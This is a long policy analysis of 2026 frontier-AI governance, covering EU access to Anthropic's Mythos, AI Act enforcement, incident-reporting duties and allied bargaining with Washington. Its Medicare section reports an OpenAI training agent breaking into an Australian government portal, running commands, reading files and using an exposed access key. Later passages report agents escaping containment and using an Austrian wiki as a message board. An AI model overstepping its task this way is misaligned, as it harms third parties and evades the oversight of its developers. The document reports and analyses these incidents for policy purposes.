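The export order was in force for only 18 days of the five months. About seven weeks passed before Anthropic made its offer, another two between the offer and the order, and 72 days after Commerce lifted the order. An exemption from export control would therefore not have removed most of the delay, although the order complicated the talks and may have prolonged them. Bloomberg reports months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Brussels may have had good reason to bargain, since a company with access to EU systems could itself become a security risk. Outsiders cannot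 tell how much of the remaining delay came from Anthropic, the Commission or the White House.

OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The wait for Mythos was therefore less harmful to ENISA than five months without any advanced model would have been.

### How long defenders stay ahead

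In July, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos, criminals could have downloaded an equivalent model between early August and early November. ENISA would have started testing a month after the earlier date, or two months before the later one.

Anthropic predicted a longer timeline. On 2 June the company said it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

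| Estimate | When others match the April preview | Time left to ENISA on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's lag, 4 months | Early August 2026 | None |
| AISI's lag, 7 months | Early November 2026 | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's forecast, 6 months from June | Early December 2026 | Nearly 3 months |
| Anthropic's forecast, 12 months from June | Early June 2027 | Nearly 9 months |

ENISA's wait and AISI's lag are not strictly comparable. AISI's lag is the time between one model's release and another's, and it may not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. ENISA's wait runs from a restricted preview to the testing of a newer version. Testing is only a first step for defenders, who must then find flaws and get someone to repair them. Attackers have more work to do too, because a good score on a simulated network does not guarantee success against a real one that people are monitoring.

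The four-month estimate was probably too pessimistic for Mythos, since Kimi K3 was still clearly behind the best American models in the July tests. But even a rough comparison suggests that defenders' advantage lasts months rather than years, and that a five-month wait can use up most of it. The advantage may also be shrinking. In 2025 AISI put the lag at six to ten months, and with that lag ENISA would have had one to five months left.

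Repair time reduces the margin further. If ENISA had two months left and reported a flaw on its first day of testing, a patch that took the average two weeks would arrive in time. If the maker needed the full 90 days, the patch would arrive after attackers had the tool to find the same flaw.

### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. One task was to research government spending per person in Victoria on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics.

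Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government tabled on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then moved to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without a password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server.

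The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Australia had no warning for almost three months, and OpenAI accounted for most of the delay.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not noticed the intrusion | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days |
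| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia finds the email, confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, and it also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to start work on the message. OpenAI was responsible for most of the 84 days, but Australia could have shortened the delay that followed by giving AI companies a contact who answers at any hour.

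The first notice was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this. But OpenAI's public statement in late September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A security team that knows an intruder has credentials will replace them immediately, so this detail should not have waited for a public statement.

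Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 23 September. Marles said the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had received configuration details and logs from a New South Wales crime-statistics site. OpenAI apologised on 29 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

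OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned to notify people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Australia depended on OpenAI both to notice the intrusion and to report it. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

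OpenAI's practice seems to have improved. Kwon said the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had let it warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. One quick warning during a national scandal is weak evidence of how the company will behave in two years. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also reviewing tests back to November 2025, so more old cases may emerge.

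OpenAI has had a written policy on publishing cases of model misalignment since 16 September, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. None mentioned the Medicare portal case, although the company had known about it for at least a month. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that complex cases involving outside parties go to a "Large Investigation" track. According to press coverage, simpler cases have deadlines of six or twelve business days, but OpenAI promises only an initial notice as soon as possible for cases affecting third parties. The cases most likely to involve a foreign government therefore have no fixed publication date.

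### Whether US officials knew before Canberra

The public record does not show whether any US official knew of the intrusion before 10 September. Information Age's timeline of the tabled documents mentions no US official up to 19 September, and OpenAI's reported statements do not mention a warning to Washington. OpenAI could hardly have told US officials before it noticed the intrusion itself, so any head start they got from the company was probably about a month at most. OpenAI was in regular contact with US agencies that summer about its new models, but this does not show that it told them about an old test run.

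No public arrangement required US officials to tell the Australian government if they did know, and the June order contains no such duty. As Five Eyes partners, the two countries may have private understandings about cyber threats, but neither government has cited one in this case. The US plan for an AI-incident channel with China came two weeks after OpenAI's email.

Axios reports that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. The agent's Medicare intrusion was such an incident. It happened six weeks before officials finished the framework, but OpenAI discovered it after that, so a reporting rule in the final text might have applied to it.

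Axios' sources were describing public reporting, so the unpublished text might still contain a confidential reporting procedure. The framework also might not cover this model, because officials designed it for models headed for release and OpenAI never intended to release this one. To protect allies, a rule would have to cover any sufficiently capable model that a company runs, including one it plans to use only internally.

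### Duties to notify in other fields

The closest precedent between governments is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union first publicly acknowledged the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September. If an accident could spread significant radiation across a border, the state responsible must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must also send them the information they need to limit the damage.

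Cybersecurity laws usually require the organisation that suffers an attack to report it. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, for example, gives operators 12 hours to report an incident with a significant impact once they become aware of it. Such a law does not help when the victim is unaware of the attack. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering these cases, since it requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

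| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention of 1986 | The state responsible | States that may be affected | At once |
| Australia's infrastructure law | The operator that suffers the incident | The Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours for a significant impact |
| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Whoever finds the flaw | The software's maker | No legal deadline; the public normally hears within 90 days |
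| OpenAI's promise after the Medicare case | OpenAI | The affected organisation | Immediately |

A treaty on the nuclear model would require the United States to warn Australia, but US officials can pass on only what they know. Under the present voluntary arrangements, they may not learn of a danger until a developer chooses to report it. A treaty would therefore need a domestic rule requiring developers to report to US officials. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting requirement could serve as that rule if Congress passed the bill and let officials forward the reports to allies.

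Allies can set their own reporting rules. Australia could require any AI company that does business there to tell the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate directly about incidents. The government is considering mandatory reporting and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome a reporting rule. Such a law would be harder to enforce against a company with no Australian business, and it would have limited effect if the deadline started only when the company noticed an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's warning forward from 10 September to about 15 August, but the first 55 days would still have passed without a warning. To shorten that period, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and check their records promptly.

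### Keeping flaws quiet until someone repairs them

There are good reasons not to publish everything at once. The Medicare portal stayed online until 15 September, so a detailed public report in August could have shown others how to break in. Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the case without mutual agreement. Early reports also contain mistakes, as OpenAI's email did, and too many reports can hide the urgent ones. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down already had more reports than they could handle.

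These are reasons to delay publication, but not to delay telling the organisation that can fix the problem. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline in August if OpenAI had phoned. OpenAI could have marked its findings as provisional and corrected them as it learned more.

The choice is harder when many governments use the same flawed product. Telling all of them about the flaw before a patch exists lets them protect themselves, but each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak, as with an unreleased model. The sender can reduce that risk by leaving out how the attack works. For example, it could tell agencies only to switch off a particular feature until the patch arrives, although a clever attacker might work out the flaw from that.

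Keeping a flaw secret is less useful once attackers are using it, because they don't need a report to find it. By then the people at risk are mainly those who haven't heard about the flaw, and an ally outside GOLD EAGLE could easily be among them. The framework could require a private warning to the victim within days, wherever the victim is, and a public report once the flaw is fixed or attackers have started to use it. Under these rules, in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have warned Services Australia in mid-August and published its report after the portal went offline.

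## Whether the EU can enforce its own AI law without seeing the US rules

The EU's AI Act contains a reporting duty like the one Australia lacked in the Medicare case, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. The Act applies to developers of any nationality, so the Commission can enforce much of it without reading the US framework. It will have more trouble getting information that only US officials and the developer hold, and it may have no authority over a model that nobody in Europe can buy.

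### Duties under the AI Act

Every developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build the model into their products, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with "systemic risk", the Act adds four duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out:

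- The developer evaluates the model, partly through adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it.
- It assesses the risks and reduces them.
- It keeps records of serious incidents and reports them to the authorities.
- It protects the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects these developers to consider cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The benchmark in the June order covers only cyber offence.

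Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, even if training has not ended. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice owe the AI Office

The duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that gives developers a way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed, and a company that hasn't must show compliance some other way. The Code's chapter on safety and security calls for these documents:

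| Document | What it contains | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable | Within five business days of the company confirming it, and again after each update |
| Model Report | One model's risks, test results and safeguards, and the case for releasing it | By the model's release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
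| First incident report | What happened and which model was involved | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Final incident report | Causes and remedies | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

If the Medicare portal had been Belgian and the intrusion had counted as a serious breach under the Code, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 17 August, five days after the company noticed the intrusion. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September. But the report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office, which would then have had to warn the Belgian agency.

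### Powers in force since 2 August 2026

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the Commission's powers to four articles of the Act. Among them, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or have others do so, and require access for that purpose. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before issuing such an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

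Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion for breaking a safety duty, giving a misleading answer or refusing to give access.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set covered copyright and training data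 and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries.

The requests are probably legally binding, as Mondaq says, even though the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about some other AI products, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents, which had escaped over the summer, had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. Cornelißen cites press coverage that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September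 Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. Both had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since. The Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information", though press reports had called this an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has not fined anyone or restricted a model under these powers.

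### One model through both systems

Suppose an American company trains a closed model, Heron, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in Europe. Heron is very good at hacking. Suppose also that the company has signed the EU's Code and takes part in the US framework, and that the framework follows the sequence in the June order. The dates are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What US officials get | What the AI Office gets |
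|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company commits to a training run above the EU threshold | Nothing | A notice by 18 January |
| 1 March | The NSA finds that Heron is covered, and the US review begins | The model | Nothing |
| 15 March | Reviewers ask for a stricter filter | The company's response | Nothing |
| 31 March | American banks and power companies receive Heron as trusted partners | The list of partners, which officials have cleared | Nothing |
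| 3 May | General release, including in the EU | Nothing new | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| 24 May | Last day for a delayed Model Report | Nothing new | The full report |

The EU learns of Heron six weeks before the US review begins, because its notification requirement is based on computing power and applies before a model is finished. It then receives nothing for 15 weeks. The full Model Report could arrive 12 weeks after US officials received the model and three weeks after Europeans started using it.

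The EU has no approval step before release, so its timetable can't conflict with the American one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a Commission power to evaluate models before release, but a Commission official has since said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The AI Office could ask the company about Heron in March, but under that policy it would depend on the company's voluntary cooperation.

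### Where the two procedures could collide

The June order's nondisclosure terms may only stop officials from leaking the company's secrets. If they also stop the company from repeating what officials told it, the company might leave the US findings out of its Model Report. The Code allows redactions that national security law requires, which would cover a classified test score. That exception might not cover findings the company agreed to keep confidential in a voluntary programme, because such a promise is an agreement rather than a law. The company could then have to break either its promise to the US government or its duty to the EU.

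The AI Office would lose little if the company had run good cyber tests of its own, because the company could send those results and omit only the NSA's. The loss would be serious if the NSA had found a danger that the company's tests missed.

Heron falls under both systems, but other models could fall under only one. A huge closed model with weak hacking skills could cross the EU threshold and stay below the classified one. A small, efficient model that hacked well could cross only the classified threshold, and the Commission would then have to notice and designate it without knowing that the NSA already had. The biggest difference concerns open models, which the US framework excludes, according to Axios. Under the EU Act, an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office can demand Kimi K3's test results if Moonshot supplies the model in Europe and it meets the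 threshold. Virkkunen's requests in August also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

Heron's Model Report should describe the stricter filter that reviewers requested on 15 March, since it is one of the safeguards at release, but the company need not disclose that US officials asked for it or why. The AI Office might then approve of a filter that blocks a Belgian hospital's security team from checking its own network, without knowing that the company had a less restrictive version in February. The nearest real case is the new filter Anthropic introduced after the June export order, but Anthropic announced that change publicly.

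| Collision | What is documented | What is only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The order provides for nondisclosure terms, and the US benchmark is classified | A developer withholds something from the AI Office because of them |
| Thresholds | The two tests differ, and only the EU covers open models | One side misses a dangerous model that the other has identified |
| Requested changes | Anthropic changed a filter after US intervention and said so | A developer makes a change that the AI Office never learns of |
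| Order of access | ONCD reportedly asked developers to make Britain's AISI wait | ONCD makes a similar request about the AI Office |

Nobody has reported a case in which the US framework stopped a developer from meeting an EU duty. That is weak reassurance, because a developer that kept quiet at the US government's request would not announce it. The AI Office could find out more by asking every signatory whether any agreement with a government limits what it can put in its reports. A signatory could answer yes or no without revealing the terms, unless the terms themselves were secret.

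### Models that never reach the European market

The Act's duties apply only when a developer places its model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether for payment or free. If the company had continued to limit Heron to American banks and power companies after 31 March, it would probably not have had to give the AI Office a Model Report. Such releases already happen, as when Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations in September. Developers usually place the tightest restrictions on the models with the most dangerous capabilities, so the AI Office may know least about those models.

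It is hard to say when a model counts as being on the EU market. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying one power company in Spain would probably be enough. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is less clear, since an agency that tests a model is not an ordinary customer. It is also unclear whether the model would be on the market if an American bank on the partner list let its Frankfurt staff use it. The Commission could clarify such cases, but Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

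The gap is narrower when a developer also sells a safer version of a restricted model. Fable 5 is on sale in Europe, so the Commission could evaluate it and ask what the underlying model, which it shares with Mythos 5, can do without the safeguards. The Commission could not do this for a model that has no public version.

According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Act also applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believes happened with Hugging Face. Lawyers dispute this interpretation (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

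The Act's text supports both readings. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. The Act's research exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a live website is acting in the real world. But the exemption expressly covers testing before a model goes on the market, and "real world conditions" refers to trials that a company plans, while nobody planned these attacks. A developer can also argue that its Article 55 duties apply only to models it has placed on the EU market. The Commission's reading seems to fit the Act's purpose better than its wording, so a court could well reject it.

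It is also unclear whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources say that the October requests included this question. If no such organisation was affected, the Commission will have chosen a poor case for its argument.

Even if the courts agree with the Commission, this reading gives Brussels authority only after something has gone wrong, so the AI Office would not be entitled to a risk assessment of an American-only model beforehand. The Commission's strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the European market, would also achieve nothing against a model that nobody sells there. The Commission could still fine a company with large worldwide sales, and that threat may be enough to get answers. Sevenard and Cook's criticism of Europe's reliance on rules is strongest for such models and much weaker for one like Fable 5, whose developer wants European customers.

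### "Non-negotiable" rules and the American complaint

The Commission's public position has hardly changed. In April, when it announced talks with Washington on digital policy, a spokesperson said that "our legislation is non-negotiable", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. In late September, Virkkunen acknowledged that the United States opposed international regulation and said that the EU would keep applying its own rules, as mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026) reports. She argued that people must trust a technology before they adopt it, and that well-made rules help build that trust.

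However, the EU amended the Act this year to postpone its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. American officials can fairly ask why the EU will change the law for its own industry but refuse to discuss it with them. The Commission can reply that the amendments went through the EU's own legislative process and left the duties for the most powerful models in force.

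During a visit to Europe in April, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the AI Act had a "stifling effect" on AI development there and could make Europe miss an economic revolution. caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that in September Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, favoured cooperation on AI but said that Washington would not let anyone regulate American companies so much that they failed to outpace China.

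The direct burden of the EU rules on frontier models looks modest. The hypothetical company waits up to 30 days for US officials before it can supply its partners, while the EU steps add no waiting time. Several of the largest American developers also volunteered for the Code. The complaint about legal risk is stronger. A company can't easily plan for a law that may cover its internal tests, when a mistake could cost 3% of its turnover. It also has to explain the same model to two governments that do not share their findings. Washington could reduce that burden by letting developers reuse parts of the US review in their European reports.

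A market restriction would harm Europeans too. If the Commission withdrew a model, a Dutch hospital would lose access to it, as it would under an American export order, although the structured dialogue should give the hospital more warning. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises project managers to list a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk.

Most of the American anger has been about EU laws other than the AI Act. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large online platforms. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, also bases its argument for trade retaliation on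 the Digital Markets Act. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could draw the AI Act into the same dispute. The Commission would then have to weigh each step against the risk of new tariffs, even if its legal case was sound.

### The EU-US technology dialogue

The Commission said on 1 April that it was in talks with Washington to set up a dialogue on "digital technologies and markets". By the end of the month, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that Brussels had agreed to open it (Corlin and Tadeo, *'We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, 2026). In June the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Virkkunen would lead the dialogue and that it would cover AI, chips, cybersecurity and the EU's digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026).

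The EU and the US seem to want different things from their tech talks. EU officials said the talks would clarify policies and would not be a joint committee on enforcement cases (Crofts and Hirst, 2026, *EU says US tech talks will 'clarify' approach not meddle in enforcement*). But Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reported that the US government would be involved in implementing the rules. Letting US officials comment on a draft guideline would be ordinary consultation, but letting them comment on whether to fine OpenAI would make it hard to believe the Commission's claim that its law is non-negotiable.

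The Google fine then soured the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in July that the EU's actions undermined his efforts at "responsible, constructive dialogue". The Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, welcomed further talks but said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy". A month later, Scott (2026) wrote in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* that many officials on both sides privately saw more agreement than they could admit, but that cooperation had no chance for now. He attributed the distrust to the White House's attempt early that year to acquire Greenland rather than to any dispute over technology. Nobody has since reported an agreement on AI from the dialogue.

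The dialogue would be a good place to settle the narrower problems between the two procedures. US officials could confirm in writing that the framework does not stop developers from giving the AI Office their own test results, or from saying that they changed a model at a government's request. In return, the Commission could promise to protect what it received and not to ask for the classified score. Neither side would have to change its laws, and the Commission would not need to read the framework. The Commission would still have no right to see a model that a developer sold only in the US.

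## Whether separate deals with Washington can replace a joint arrangement

The EU-US dialogue is one of several separate conversations allied governments held about AI in 2026. Britain lobbied the White House and regained early testing for AISI. The European Commission spent months negotiating with Anthropic over ENISA's access to Mythos. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore joined American supply-chain agreements. Axios concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners on the most advanced AI "only in some cases".

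Under a joint arrangement, a group of allies would ask Washington for the same terms, and no member would accept a private deal in the meantime. The terms might include early access for government testers, notice before a cut-off and prompt warning of incidents. Separate deals are faster. Washington reportedly dropped its request about AISI 17 days after the press revealed it, and ten governments would have been very unlikely to agree on a letter in that time. Separate deals also suit countries that want different things. But an ally that negotiates alone has less to offer, and Washington can give it terms that the other allies never see.

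### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. Компьютерное Обозрение's *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій* reports that the founders listed frontier models as an area for partnerships. But a partnership could mean joint investment or ordinary sales, and need not include early access.

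The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Thirteen days earlier, the US Commerce Department had banned foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the ban stayed in force for five days after the signing. The EU joined a group of "trusted allies and partners" while a US export order barred its own citizens from using the two models.

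On the same day, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, did not answer a reporter's questions about Anthropic at the event. He did say that Washington managed the release of its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners around the world" did not get attacked, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports. Protecting allies is a reasonable defence for delaying the public release of a dangerous model, but the June order also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

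On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

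Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the short text. The signatories agree that sensitive technologies need protection, along with the critical infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power and communications. They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposes five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and AI security and resilience.

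The text comes closest to addressing access to models in its preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This wording gives allies no rights. The text also contains no promise to consult them before the United States makes a rule or restricts a model.

The Declaration's definition of sensitive technologies could even work against allies that want access. It covers software and knowledge whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks, which is broad enough to include a frontier model's weights. The signatories also reaffirm that they will cooperate to protect such technologies from "undue access". It would therefore be easier for US officials to cite the Declaration when restricting a model than for a Japanese minister to cite it when asking for one. The minister's best argument would be the signatories'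 statement that resilience comes from "reducing excessive dependencies", though they presumably had China in mind.

Membership gave Singapore little protection from new US export controls. On 16 November, the day after the signing, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore and four other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The requirement was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in third countries, and American officials could argue that the signatories had endorsed this kind of protection. A Singaporean company could fairly reply that its government had just become a partner in protecting these supply chains but had received no exemption, while the company's American competitors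 had.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but lists the usual criticisms: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

### What Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Canada have obtained

Japan has the most formal ties of the five. It has joined Pax Silica, and it has a framework agreement with the United States that partly covers critical materials for AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. South Korea is also a founder of Pax Silica, and it hosted the July meeting of the international testing network. The published terms of these arrangements do not give Tokyo or Seoul early access to American models, though both governments may have asked for it privately.

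Australia has similar memberships and also belongs to Five Eyes. After the Medicare intrusion, it obtained a promise of immediate notice in future cases from OpenAI, not from Washington. Singapore got a place in the San Francisco working groups, but four days after the signing it was subject to a licensing requirement.

Canada has been the most outspoken. Carney called for alternatives to American models in June, then backed a US-led AI coalition at the G7 a few days later. Before a G20 technology meeting in September, his government signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, while Washington wanted no new bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*).

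These countries already meet American officials in several groups, none of which was set up to negotiate access to models.

| Ally | Pax Silica | Five Eyes | International testing network | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Since June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Founder | No | Yes | Yes |
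| Singapore | Founder | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Founder | No | Yes | Yes |

The testing network is the only group that includes all seven. Its members mostly work on testing methods, and the NSA does not take part. But the allies could draft a common request there without setting up a new group.

### The allies' bargaining problem

Suppose two allies, A and B, each want early access to American models. Each can insist on a joint arrangement or make its own deal. The payoffs in the table are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

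| | B insists on a joint arrangement | B deals alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on a joint arrangement** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A deals alone** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both allies insist on a joint arrangement, each gets a payoff of 4, because together they have more to offer and Washington cannot play one against the other. If both make separate deals, each gets 2. If only one makes a separate deal, it gets 3, and the ally that insisted on a joint arrangement gets nothing because it has no partner.

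Both the joint arrangement and separate deals are stable outcomes here. If A expects B to insist on a joint arrangement, A gets 4 by insisting too and 3 by dealing alone, so it has no reason to leave. If A expects B to deal alone, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by insisting. Both allies would prefer the joint arrangement, but they can still end up with separate deals because neither is sure what the other will do.

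How sure do they have to be? Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will insist. Insisting is worth 4*q* to A on average, and dealing alone is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Insisting is better when

4*q* > *q* + 2, or *q* > 2/3.

A therefore needs to be more than two-thirds confident that B will stay. If Washington raised the value of its offer to the first ally to leave from 3 to 3.5, A would need to be more than 80% confident.

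Now raise the lone dealer's payoff from 3 to 5.

| | B insists on a joint arrangement | B deals alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on a joint arrangement** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A deals alone** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Trust no longer helps, because A does better by dealing alone whatever B does. If B insists, A gets 5 by dealing alone instead of 4, and if B deals alone, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true of B, so both deal alone and get 2 each, half of what they would get if both insisted. Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

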